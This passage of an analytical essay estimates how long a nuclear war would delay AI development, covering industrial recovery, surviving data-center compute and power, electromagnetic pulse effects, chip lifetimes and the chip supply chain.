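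| The state can pool surviving chips | Yes | Perhaps, if central government survives | Perhaps at a few sites |
| Software progress continues | Yes | More slowly, with fewer researchers and experiments | Barely |

The model fits a limited exchange best. If the fighting stayed in eastern Europe, chip production would probably continue for a while even without new chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, and the direct loss of compute could delay AI development by months rather than years. A war around Taiwan would be closer to the cases in which the attacker hits chip production, and the delay in those cases can reach several years. Either war could also slow data center construction, so even for a limited exchange, the time needed to replace lost compute is a lower limit on the delay.

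After a large exchange with little cooling, pooling and any surviving chips and copies of model weights would still help, but factories would no longer replace the losses on schedule. One to five years would be an optimistic estimate for the combatants. Countries outside the war would keep more of their economies, but most have few AI chips. If Taiwan, South Korea and Japan escaped attack, they would still have factories but would lose many of their largest customers and some essential suppliers. In a severe nuclear winter, hardly any of the economic assumptions would hold, and the model's range would be almost useless for estimating the delay.

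### Military reasons to continue

People who expect a short delay can reply that governments would not treat AI as an ordinary industry after a war. The model's author thought a state that understood what ASI could do would probably accept enormous economic and other damage to get it first. The fear that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described could also grow after a nuclear attack, because each side would have new proof that the other was willing to destroy it. The author expected an attacked state to move its AI projects into scattered, hardened facilities under military control, which would protect them but probably make construction slower and more expensive.

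Governments would also need AI for work they had already handed over to it. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than half of US agencies are adopting AI agents, and that such agents already manage complex tasks in emergency response, transport, telecommunications, banking and health care. It therefore describes data centers as strategic assets. After a war, this need would give governments a reason to restore power to some data centers early.

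But restoring these services would mainly require existing models. Training better ones would need another motive, such as fear of a rival, and a large exchange might destroy the rival's data centers and laboratories too. The combatants would then have less reason to race, unless one of them had kept much more of its AI industry or an undamaged third country was catching up. The military motive is therefore strongest after a limited exchange, when both sides can still compete and have reason to expect another war.

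## The view that the answer turns on whether industrial society survives

AI development requires an industrial economy. A third group of writers therefore starts by asking whether industrial society would survive a given catastrophe and, if not, whether the survivors would industrialize again. None of these writers estimates how long a nuclear war would delay AI, and most were interested in human extinction or the very long-term future. But their work suggests that if industry collapsed everywhere, AI development might not resume until a later society industrialized, which could take anywhere from decades to thousands of years.

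### Losing the frontier, industry or agriculture

A country loses the AI frontier when it can no longer train the most capable models but still has power stations, factories and universities. It can run older models and make or buy simpler chips. Estimates of a delay of a few years mostly assume this kind of loss.

A country that loses industry can still farm, repair machines and perhaps run small generators, but it cannot make any chips. Its people might use existing models on salvaged computers until the parts wore out, but they would have to rebuild industry before they could develop new AI.

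Without agriculture, survivors would live in scattered groups by hunting, fishing and gathering. They would have no surplus food to support specialists, and prewar chips would probably fail long before anyone could use them again.

A nuclear war could have all three effects in different places. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2021), Rodriguez stressed that catastrophes are uneven, so society could break down on one continent and carry on in others. She named New Zealand, Chile and the Pacific islands as places that might do relatively well, though much would depend on who still had food. AI development would therefore depend more on how the best-placed industrial region fared than on the world average.

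Undamaged regions can also help damaged ones. The bomb destroyed or damaged about 90 percent of Hiroshima's buildings, yet trains were running again within days and the population recovered within a decade. But Hiroshima was one city in a country that still had railways, engineers and a government, and nobody could send that kind of help after a worldwide collapse.

### Estimates of recovery

Writers define collapse differently. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead considered any catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people. He guessed that full recovery was significantly more likely than not, but called the odds highly uncertain because there are almost no comparable cases in history. The Black Death killed perhaps 30 to 60 percent of Europeans, but it came before rapid technological progress began, so it is weak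 evidence about whether such progress would survive a similar shock.

Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, expected that a civilization that lost key technologies and a large part of its population would fully recover in a few decades to a couple of hundred years. William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* has a chapter on losing the ability to make most industrial technology. According to a summary of the chapter by the video channel A Happier World, humanity would probably recover even if 99 percent of people died, though it could take centuries. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter for *How worlds collapse* (Centeno, 2023), also thought a collapse without recovery was unlikely but could not be ruled out.

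Rodriguez drafted the most detailed estimate in 2019 and 2020 and published it in 2022, warning that it was incomplete, no longer reflected her views and was probably substantially wrong in places. She had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. She did not give new figures, so the old ones are useful mainly for showing what the answer depends on.

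Rodriguez started from a world that has lost both industry and agriculture. Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so she expected it to return within years wherever the climate allowed. The return of industry was harder to estimate because industry has begun only once. She assumed an average wait of 10,000 years between farming and industry, or 90,000 years if Britain's Industrial Revolution was a very lucky accident. She then divided these waits by how much she expected the remains of the old civilization to speed up recovery.

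| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Leftover machines and materials, minus used-up natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge, mainly in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology after the catastrophe | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All factors multiplied | About 3 to 90 times |

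The result is 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case. The true uncertainty is wider because these ranges treat the original wait as fixed. She calculated that a wait averaging 10,000 years could actually last anywhere from 500 to 30,000. Institutions provide the largest speed-up, although she called that part of the estimate very speculative. Without that speed-up, the best case would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

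Rodriguez also put the odds of recovery at 97 to 99.99 percent. This is the chance that no natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, wipes out humanity before industry returns. The calculation assumes that industry would return eventually, so it is not evidence against permanent stagnation.

History suggests that rebuilding industrial society would take about 5,000 years if nothing sped it up. In the Near East, farming took roughly 2,000 years to become established after the first attempts. Wand and Hoyer found in 2024 that societies then typically needed about 2,500 years to become complex pre-industrial states, and the change to modern industrial wealth took about 500 more. This estimate would fit survivors who had lost nearly everything, including their books. If they kept farming, books and a memory of industry, Ladish's range of decades to centuries is more plausible.

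### What survivors would have and what they would lack

Much knowledge would survive on paper. According to Rodriguez, the world has about 2.6 million libraries, 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear allies. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries.

Surviving machines would be useful both as tools and as examples to copy. The first precise metal screw thread took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to make, but survivors who found one long screw could use it to cut many more. But examples are not always enough. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build in concrete and did not regain it until 1824, even though Roman concrete buildings were still standing. Rodriguez thought books made such losses less likely today, but she accepted that people learn much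 of medicine and science by working beside someone who already has the skill. Chipmaking depends heavily on such skills.

Knowing that a technology is possible would save much time. One commenter on Rodriguez's draft estimated that even hunter-gatherers could rebuild industry in about 200 years: 100 to reach the level of ancient Athens and 100 more to copy what the old civilization had left. In the commenter's view, invention took most of the time the first time, and rulers would pay for science if they knew it had once produced cannons and bombers. China industrialized quickly by copying, cutting the share of its workforce in farming from about 80 percent to 25 percent in 50 years. But it could buy machines from countries that already had industry, which survivors of a worldwide collapse could not do.

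The most common objection to a quick recovery is that fuel would be scarce. Miners and drillers have already used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, and A Happier World warns that 80 million survivors would find it very hard to industrialize without accessible coal. Rodriguez expected scarcer resources to slow recovery but not prevent it. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850, and its coal lies close enough to the surface to dig without advanced technology. A war would not destroy coal in the ground, but a large deposit in Wyoming would do little for survivors in South America until ocean trade resumed.

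Survivors could also burn charcoal instead of coal and run engines on alcohol or on wood gas, which many Europeans used during the world wars. But all of these fuels take land, and running even one car on alcohol would take a huge amount of it. Water and wind power would help more with electricity than with steel and cement, which need great heat. Depletion is therefore more likely to slow industry and limit its size than to prevent it. That would still be a serious problem for AI, which needs a lot of electricity beyond what people need for the basics.

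The size of the population limits how far people can specialize. In her interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez estimated that after a loss of 90 percent, the population could return to its old size in about 100 years at the fastest growth rate on record, or 240 years at the rate of early farming societies. After a loss of 99 percent, recovery would take about 200 or 480 years at the same rates. That loss would leave 80 million people, about as many as live in Germany today, and Germany cannot make an advanced AI chip on its own. Small groups also lose skills over time, because few pupils become better than their teachers. The population might not grow at all, since birth rates in many countries were already low before the war.

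### The case for permanent stagnation

The strongest reason to expect stagnation is that nobody knows why rapid progress began. Beckstead asked several historians and economists and got conflicting answers. David Christian thought it essentially inevitable that a species able to pass on large amounts of knowledge would eventually use fossil fuels. Joel Mokyr argued that the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual European culture of experimenting and putting science to practical use. He thought nobody would ever have developed digital computers without that culture.

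A nuclear war could damage scientific culture out of proportion to the number of people it killed. Beckstead supposed that progress needs experienced scientists, students who learn from them, innovators who turn discoveries into products, and institutions that support all of these people. Innovative science is concentrated in a fairly small number of places, and a large nuclear exchange would hit many of them. He thought progress could stall for several decades, or that scientific culture could even end.

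Pessimists can also point out that industry has begun only once. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, a forum post about a talk by Jebari, suggests that this may be because British industry spread too fast for any other society to industrialize independently, but calls this explanation very speculative. Rodriguez noted that some historians think the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrializing, but both cases could equally show that promising starts tend to fail.

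Industry could also restart but remain too weak to spread. If fuel and minerals were expensive, the economy might grow no faster than the population, and extra output would feed more people instead of paying for factories and research. One online commenter expected a world of poor masses ruled by a military aristocracy that spent all its resources on keeping its weapons. Such rulers would have a motive to industrialize if a rival did, but perhaps not if they feared that factories and educated workers would threaten their power.

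Together, these arguments make it hard to defend the claim that recovery is nearly certain, though none of them shows that stagnation is likely. They apply mainly to a worldwide collapse, because if even one large region kept its industry and universities, nobody would have to repeat the Industrial Revolution.

### From industry back to AI

Industry could recover long before AI does. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, a forum post, criticizes writers for rarely defining recovery. It proposes counting a civilization as recovered once it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the point at which it could cause its own collapse. The world of 1945, which had just built nuclear weapons, was arguably at that point. It had a few early electronic computers and no transistors, and AI as capable as today's was about 80 years away.

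Survivors would not need to repeat the discoveries of those 80 years if they still had books describing them. A small shelf of books could cover how a transistor works, how a computer stores and runs a program, and how to train a neural network, the kind of model behind today's AI. Researchers originally spent decades on other approaches, such as writing out rules of reasoning by hand. A recovering society could skip those and use its first powerful computers for methods already known to work.

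People would have to rebuild the manufacturing and the whole chain of suppliers behind it. Engineers design each generation of chips and chipmaking machines using computers that run on earlier chips, so salvaged computers could help with the design for as long as they lasted. Another commenter on Rodriguez's draft wrote that people would probably be using computers again very quickly, but that making them is "a whole different story."

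They would also need customers. Armies and space programs bought many of the early chips, and later buyers of office computers, video games and phones paid for better ones. Nvidia made graphics chips for games long before its chips became the standard hardware for AI. A poor society of 80 million people would have no market of that size, so a government might have to pay for decades of development itself.

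If knowing what to build halved the original 80 years, AI would still arrive about 40 years after industry had returned to its 1945 level. The 40 years is only an illustration, but it shows why a forecast of industrial recovery gives only the earliest date for AI, unless the forecast explicitly includes modern chips.

### What kind of society would build AI after a collapse

Belfield thought the political and ethical systems of a recovered world mattered more than the odds of recovery. One reason came from Beckstead, who feared that superintelligent AI would be much more likely to have the wrong values if less capable scientists built it in a violent world under an authoritarian regime. He also considered the opposite argument, that a catastrophe might set back industry more than social progress and so give people more time to prepare, but he doubted it because the same catastrophe could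 damage both.

In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) disputes the claim that a recovered world would probably be less democratic. OscarD answers three arguments from Beckstead and from more recent work by MacAskill, one of which is that the war would destroy the democracies. OscarD replies that Russia, China and the Middle East would also suffer badly, while Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic, would probably suffer least. OscarD based this ranking partly on answers from AI chatbots, though a published study of resilience to a loss of sunlight also put Australia and New Zealand among the best-placed islands.

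MacAskill's second argument is that today's level of democracy is partly a historical accident, so a world that started again would probably have less of it. OscarD agrees that there might be somewhat less but thinks democracy would return. Countries with open political institutions tend to grow faster, so the first to industrialize again might well be democratic. People would also remember democracy if recovery took decades or a few centuries. OscarD also used an AI model to review 74 civilizations and found about four independent origins of democracy, which is weak evidence that it would return. Even if several democracies emerged after a collapse, a dictatorship could still be the first to build AI. The Soviet Union industrialized quickly without democracy, and it could copy foreign technology, much as survivors could copy old technology.

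The remaining argument is that survivors would be less trusting and cooperative. OscarD expects ruthless people to do well at first but thinks that communities able to cooperate would do better within a few years. In her interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez made a similar case, citing research that looting and fights over resources are rare after hurricanes and tsunamis. But these disasters are short, and help usually arrives from outside. Cooperation would be much harder to sustain through a famine lasting years.

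Denkenberger, a commenter on OscarD's post, replied that even a temporary change for the worse could have permanent effects if it shaped the values of advanced AI. This risk would probably be greatest if AI development resumed within a few years of the war, when a government might still be ruling by emergency powers, with its army in control of the surviving chips. If development resumed only after centuries, the emergency would be long over, but no one alive would remember democracy.

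## How much computing and electricity would survive

People who expect a delay of a few years assume that surviving chips could sustain AI work until factories recover. After a war, a chip would be useful only if its data center still stood, had power and cooling, and held enough working parts. A data center far from any explosion could escape damage but still have no power for years.

### Where the compute is

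Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers using satellite images and building permits. In late 2026 its list covered 99 sites, whose chips and network equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts (GW), or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead. By comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at 11 GW. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The five largest sites account for 28 percent of the power on the list.

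Most AI compute is outside the large data centers that Epoch AI has documented. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites and estimated that they held 44 percent of the world total. The rest was in smaller data centers and in large ones not yet on the list. Ten months earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had put the share of 13 large American sites at about 15 percent. Part of the increase comes from wider coverage, so it does not prove that compute has become more concentrated.

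Computing capacity is much more concentrated by country. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent, by Epoch AI's count. China's share is harder to measure. Only three of the 86 sites are Chinese, which *The Build-out*, Globaia's project mapping the data, attributes to the limits of open sources. One Chinese site that Epoch AI has studied, Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

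A war between the United States and Russia would therefore put most of the world's AI compute at risk, and about nine tenths of it if the war also drew in China. The amount destroyed would depend on the attackers' targets. Texas has 15 of the sites on Epoch AI's list, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Developers are moving away from cities and plan to build 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

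If the warheads fell on cities, many data centers would escape the blast. A 500-kiloton explosion 30 kilometers away would leave a typical data center standing, though it would probably cut the power and could kill staff who lived in the city. If the warheads fell on missile silos and air bases, blast would destroy even fewer data centers. But attacks on silos involve explosions at ground level, which create fallout that could drift from the northern Great Plains over Nebraska, Iowa and states farther east. While fallout kept staff away, pipes could freeze or leak.

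Attacks on industry would do the most damage. The Modern War Institute essay argues that giant AI campuses concentrate so much economic and military value that they will become strategic targets. Russia and the United States each have far more warheads than there are such sites, so a deliberate campaign could destroy nearly half of the world's AI compute. By Epoch AI's September estimate, 56 percent would remain even if every site then on its list were lost.

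Even if only 1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity survived, it would still be large by recent standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. One percent of that total is 171,000, about ten times the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3, one of the leading models of 2024. However, chips scattered over hundreds of small sites could not easily train such a model.

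Survivors would have plenty of buildings to move AI chips into. The United States has 5,427 data centers of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. But most could hold only a few AI chips without being rebuilt, because a rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors.

### The 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers

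Military attacks on large commercial data centers have rarely been documented, but one occurred during the Iran war of 2026. In early March, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a near miss damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power supply, and water from firefighting caused more damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Authorities also had to shut off electricity because of the fires, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

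Amazon's repair estimates grew from hours to months. The company first expected to restore connections within several hours, then expected it to take at least a day, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that by 3 March Amazon was warning of a prolonged recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* quoted its next estimate as "several months."

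After more than six months, Amazon had restored only five services in the Emirates and five in Bahrain. More than 130 remained disrupted in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). It did not expect to give another update on Bahrain until early 2027 (EnterpriseAM, *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026).

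Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometers of each other, so that one can take over from another. In Bahrain, damage to several zones exceeded what this design can withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers resumed operations from copies kept in other parts of the world. In a large nuclear exchange, one blackout or fallout plume could cover a whole region.

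These strikes are weak evidence about nuclear damage. Even the Hiroshima bomb released hundreds of thousands of times as much energy as an attack drone, which carries tens of kilograms of explosive. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) points out that the sites were not AI data centers. The power stations, ports and fire services around them still worked. Amazon could order replacements from a functioning world economy, and it had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026.

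The length of the outage is also hard to interpret. Iran hit Bahrain again in March and April, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* describes a later attack with cruise missiles. Amazon had little reason to hurry repairs under fire when its customers could move elsewhere. A government that had lost most of its data centers would try harder but have far fewer resources. The strikes are better evidence that fire, water and loss of power can put a data center out of action for months without leveling it.

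Emirati officials have raised the idea of underground data centers, and according to EnterpriseAM the government is considering spreading a planned 5 GW AI campus across the country. Both measures would make conventional attacks harder. Spreading out the campus would also help against nuclear weapons if each site had its own power, but would make training one large model harder.

### What an electromagnetic pulse would do

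Loss of electricity could disable far more computing capacity than blast damage. The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion has a fast part (E1), an intermediate part (E2) and a slow part (E3). E2 resembles lightning and is usually the least dangerous because much equipment already has lightning protection.

E1 peaks within nanoseconds and lasts about a millionth of a second. Gamma rays knock electrons loose, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them radiate. A common engineering standard uses a peak of 50,000 volts per meter, although most of the exposed area would receive less. The pulse reaches the ground as far as the horizon seen from the explosion, which is about 1,100 kilometers away for a burst 100 kilometers up and 2,200 kilometers away for one 400 kilometers up.

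Cables pick up the E1 pulse and carry the surge into equipment, where it can cause a temporary fault or burn out small components. AI chips sit inside metal cabinets, and much of their data travels through glass fiber, which does not pick up the pulse. Power supplies, cooling controls and copper network cables are more exposed. A data center could therefore lose power or cooling while most of its chips survived. Spare chips in storage would be safer because they have no cables attached. Published tests mostly cover grid equipment, industrial controllers and ordinary computers, so the damage to a modern AI data center is uncertain.

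E3 lasts from about a second to several minutes. It begins when the hot, electrically charged debris of the explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The resulting electric field is only tens of volts per kilometer, too weak to harm a chip directly, but the voltage adds up along a transmission line. A field of 20 volts per kilometer produces 4,000 volts over 200 kilometers, which drives 800 amperes through a circuit with a total resistance of 5 ohms.

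This current hardly changes direction, unlike the alternating current that grid transformers work with, so it magnetizes a transformer's iron core to its limit during part of each cycle. The transformer then overheats, distorts the grid's current and lowers the voltage. In 1989 a solar storm caused the same effect in Quebec with a much weaker field, and about six million people lost power for roughly nine hours.

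In 1962, the electromagnetic pulse from an American nuclear test 400 kilometers above the Pacific put out some of the streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, and pulses from Soviet tests over Kazakhstan damaged long power and telephone lines. Neither country's grid had the digital controls used today.

The two best-known assessments of the American grid reached very different conclusions. The EMP Commission, a panel created by Congress, published *Critical National Infrastructures* in 2008. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which gets much of its funding from electricity companies, published a study of transformers in 2017 and *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse and the Bulk Power System* in 2019.

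| | EMP Commission | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | One or a few high-altitude explosions | One high-altitude explosion |
| Method | Equipment tests and expert judgment about linked infrastructure | Equipment tests and computer models of the grid |
| E1 damage | Every control system tested failed in some way | Damaged or disrupted relays at about 5% of line terminals at 25,000 volts per meter, or 15% at 50,000 |
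| E3 damage | Possible loss of many large transformers | 3 to 14 large transformers at risk, depending on the location of the explosion |
| Result | Grid collapse in the exposed area, with recovery taking months to years | Regional blackout, with recovery similar to that from other large blackouts if utilities protect against E1 |

The peak strength of E3 is disputed. EPRI's 2019 study assumed about 35 volts per kilometer, while the EMP Commission had recommended in 2017 planning for 85, based partly on Soviet measurements. But even if the grid goes dark, probably few transformers would burn out, mainly because they need time to overheat and E3 fades within minutes.

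A failure in the Commission's tests can mean anything from a restart to permanent damage, so the tests do not show that most equipment would need replacing. EPRI's optimism about recovery depends on protection that many utilities may not have installed. E1 could also disable some of the relays that would normally disconnect a transformer before E3 could destroy it. In 2021 the US Department of Energy published standard pulse shapes for testing equipment, but these are not a new estimate of national damage.

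Both assessments concern a country that has suffered little or no other damage. EPRI's assessment is the better guide to a limited exchange with a single high-altitude explosion, because repair crews could come from undamaged regions. In a large exchange, blasts would also destroy substations, and many crews would be dead or unable to travel. Outages lasting months to years would then be plausible even if the Commission overestimated the pulse.

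### Replacing transformers

Large transformers are among the hardest parts of a grid to replace. They weigh roughly 100 to 400 tons, and manufacturers build most of them to order. In 2008 the EMP Commission counted about 2,000 in the United States that operated at 345,000 volts or more. It estimated that the world produced fewer than 100 such transformers a year and that delivery usually took one to two years.

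Deliveries have since slowed. In the second quarter of 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the United States at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects power stations to the grid. Utilities keep spares and have schemes for sharing them, but these stocks are meant for accidents, storms and local attacks.

The number of transformers lost matters more than the delivery time. Spares might cover the 3 to 14 that EPRI considered at risk. If a war destroyed 10 percent of the 2,000, replacing them would take two years of world production at the 2008 rate, even if every new transformer went to the United States. If it destroyed half, replacing them would take ten years. Production has probably grown since 2008, but the United States imports most of its large transformers, and a war could destroy factories in South Korea or Europe. India and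 Brazil also make them, but both would have other customers.

Survivors would not need to replace every transformer. Destroyed cities would use little electricity, so engineers could move working transformers from the outskirts of those cities to places that still needed them, if the voltages and designs matched. They could also run small separate grids around surviving power stations. A data center close to a working power station might need only a few transformers and could restart long before the national grid.

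### Power without the grid

Backup systems at data centers are designed for short outages. Batteries supply power for the few minutes diesel generators take to start, and the fuel on site typically lasts one to three days. A large generator burns about a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 600,000 liters a day, or 20 large tanker trucks' worth.

Data centers would compete with hospitals, farms and armies for diesel. In one Cold War scenario described by Stoutland and colleagues, an attack with ten missiles destroyed about two thirds of American oil refining capacity. A government might give diesel to a small data center with an urgent job, but it seems unlikely to supply a large training site for months.

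Some new AI sites generate their own power from natural gas. The Modern War Institute describes a proposed campus in Utah with its own pipeline and a 9 GW power station. Such a site could run without the grid as long as gas arrived. But the gas comes from wells and processing plants through pipelines whose compressors may need grid electricity. Gas turbines also need new parts in their hottest sections after about 25,000 hours, or roughly three years of continuous use, and only a few companies make those parts.

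The United States produces more gas than it uses, so its surviving sites would not need imported gas. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are more vulnerable. According to Epoch AI, they get 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas, much of which arrives by ship as liquefied natural gas. Even if they were not attacked, they could face severe power shortages once shipping stopped.

Nuclear power stations hold enough fuel for a year or more, but reactors normally shut down when they lose their connection to the grid, and they need outside power to restart. Hydroelectric stations are more promising because they need no fuel and many can restart without outside power. Solar panels also need no fuel, but their output would fall in a nuclear winter.

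Cooling can fail even when electricity is available. Some large data centers use up to 5 million gallons (19 million liters) of water a day, according to the Modern War Institute. Public water systems also need power, chemicals and staff. Closed cooling loops use far less water, but they still need pumps, filters and clean coolant.

Survivors could reduce all of these needs by running only part of a site. Colossus 2 draws about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 8.4 megawatts, or about 11 megawatts with cooling and other overhead. One small hydroelectric station could supply this. Diesel generators would burn about 66,000 liters of fuel a day to do the same.

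In peacetime, high electricity prices alone would not shut down many existing AI chips. Epoch AI cites an electricity cost of about $1,000 a year for an H100 that its owner could rent out for more than $15,000. After a large nuclear exchange, governments would probably ration electricity, so being able to pay for it would not guarantee a supply.

### How long surviving chips would last

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Meta traced 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the fast memory packaged with each GPU. Those 220 failures are equal to 1.3 percent of the GPUs in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year at that rate.

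The share of chips that failed permanently was probably lower than the share that had faults, because some chips recover after a restart or a minor repair. Meta's cluster was also fairly new, and weak parts tend to fail early. If one fault in three was permanent, the yearly loss would be about 3 percent. But Meta had steady power, good cooling, trained technicians and spare parts, which survivors of a nuclear war might lack.

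Failure rates vary between clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024) covers 11 months of operation at two Meta clusters that used A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100. One cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and the other had 2.34. With eight chips to a server, that is about 30 and 11 failures a year per 100 chips, but the count includes every kind of hardware fault, and most were probably repairable.

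*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared A100 chips with newer H100 chips in a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The H100 had memory errors about three times as often, although other critical parts were more reliable. So newer chips will not necessarily last longer.

The American supercomputer Titan had 18,688 GPUs and a working life of nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) reports that the GPUs went through three rounds of major repair work. Their reliability depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed heat. Chips in a hot, dusty building with unstable power would probably fail much faster than Meta's.

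The table shows what share of the surviving chips would still be usable if no new parts arrived and if the chips and the rest of each server failed permanently at the same yearly rate, r. If technicians didn't swap parts, a chip would be usable after t years only if both it and the rest of its server still worked, so the usable share would be (1 − r)^(2t). If they moved working chips into working servers, the share would rise to (1 − r)^t.

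| Permanent failures per year | 5 years, no swapping | 5 years, parts swapped | 10 years, no swapping | 10 years, parts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 86% | 54% | 74% |
| 9% | 39% | 62% | 15% | 39% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 1% | 11% |

The 3 and 9 percent rates follow from Meta's Llama 3 data, while the 20 percent rate is a guess for bad conditions. Swapping parts would help less in practice because they must match and technicians cannot replace the memory inside a chip's package. Some recent systems also join several processors on one board, so one failure can make working chips unusable.

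A shortage of electricity would make the stock of chips last longer. If survivors could power only a tenth of their chips and 9 percent of those failed each year, they would use up 0.9 percent of the original stock a year. In theory, stored chips could replace the failures and keep capacity constant for decades. But damp, corrosion and aging components would ruin some of the reserve, and the remaining technicians would need to know how to install the rest.

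Suppose that a large exchange left 40 percent of American compute undamaged, and that survivors could power a tenth of what remained. If the United States had before the war three quarters of the world total reported by Stanford HAI, survivors could run about 510,000 H100-equivalents. These would need about 560 megawatts, including cooling. Their combined capacity would be about a third of Colossus 2's, but more than 30 times that of the cluster that trained Llama 3.

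The 40 percent and the tenth are invented, but survivors would still have a lot of compute if both were much lower. If they could power only one in a hundred undamaged chips, they would still have three times the compute of the Llama 3 cluster.

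## How long it would take to make advanced chips again

Surviving chips could support a lot of AI work for years, but AI beyond the pre-war frontier would almost certainly need new ones. The wait would depend mainly on what the war destroyed. Intact chip factories could restart within months of regaining their suppliers. Building new factories would take several years, and replacing the companies that make the most specialized chipmaking machines would probably take more than a decade. Older factories could make weaker chips in the meantime.

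### From design to finished chip

The table follows an AI chip through its supply chain. The replacement times are rough judgments that assume peacetime conditions, with every other step still working.

| Step | Countries with leading suppliers in 2026 | Main suppliers | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States, Germany | 3 | Short if copies survive |
| Silicon wafers | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | 5 | 2 to 3 years |
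| Photoresist | Japan | About 4 | 1 to 3 years |
| Helium | United States, Qatar, Russia, Algeria | A few large producers | Months to switch producer, years to open a new plant |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | 1 | 10 years or more |
| Fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | 3 | 2 to 4 years or longer |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, Japan, Taiwan | 3 | 2 to 4 years |
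| Advanced packaging | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | 1 dominant | 1 to 2 years |

Losing the design software would matter least. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell almost all of it, but their customers hold many copies. Survivors could also make an existing chip again without the software. However, engineers fit each design to one company's manufacturing process, so survivors would need a fab that runs that process. Adapting the design to another process can take a year or more.

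Wafers are the polished silicon discs on which fabs print chips. SEMI (2026), an industry association, counted shipments of 3,573 million square inches in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of about 130 million standard wafers a year. AI processors use few of them. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that American production in 2026 will equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. At 25 chips per wafer, that would take about 280,000 wafers, or 0.2 percent of the total. Memory takes several times as many, but a few surviving wafer plants could probably supply enough for both.

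Photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that takes the printed pattern, would be harder to replace. Japanese companies make most of it, and it spoils within about a year, so large reserves are impractical. Helium, which cools chips during manufacturing, is also hard to stockpile because it leaks out of storage. A physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said that neon could replace it but might cost 10,000 times as much. Fabs also etch chips with bromine, and two thirds of the world's supply comes from Israel and Jordan, according to *Impact Of The West Asian War On AI Development and Diffusion* (Reddy and Reddy, 2026).

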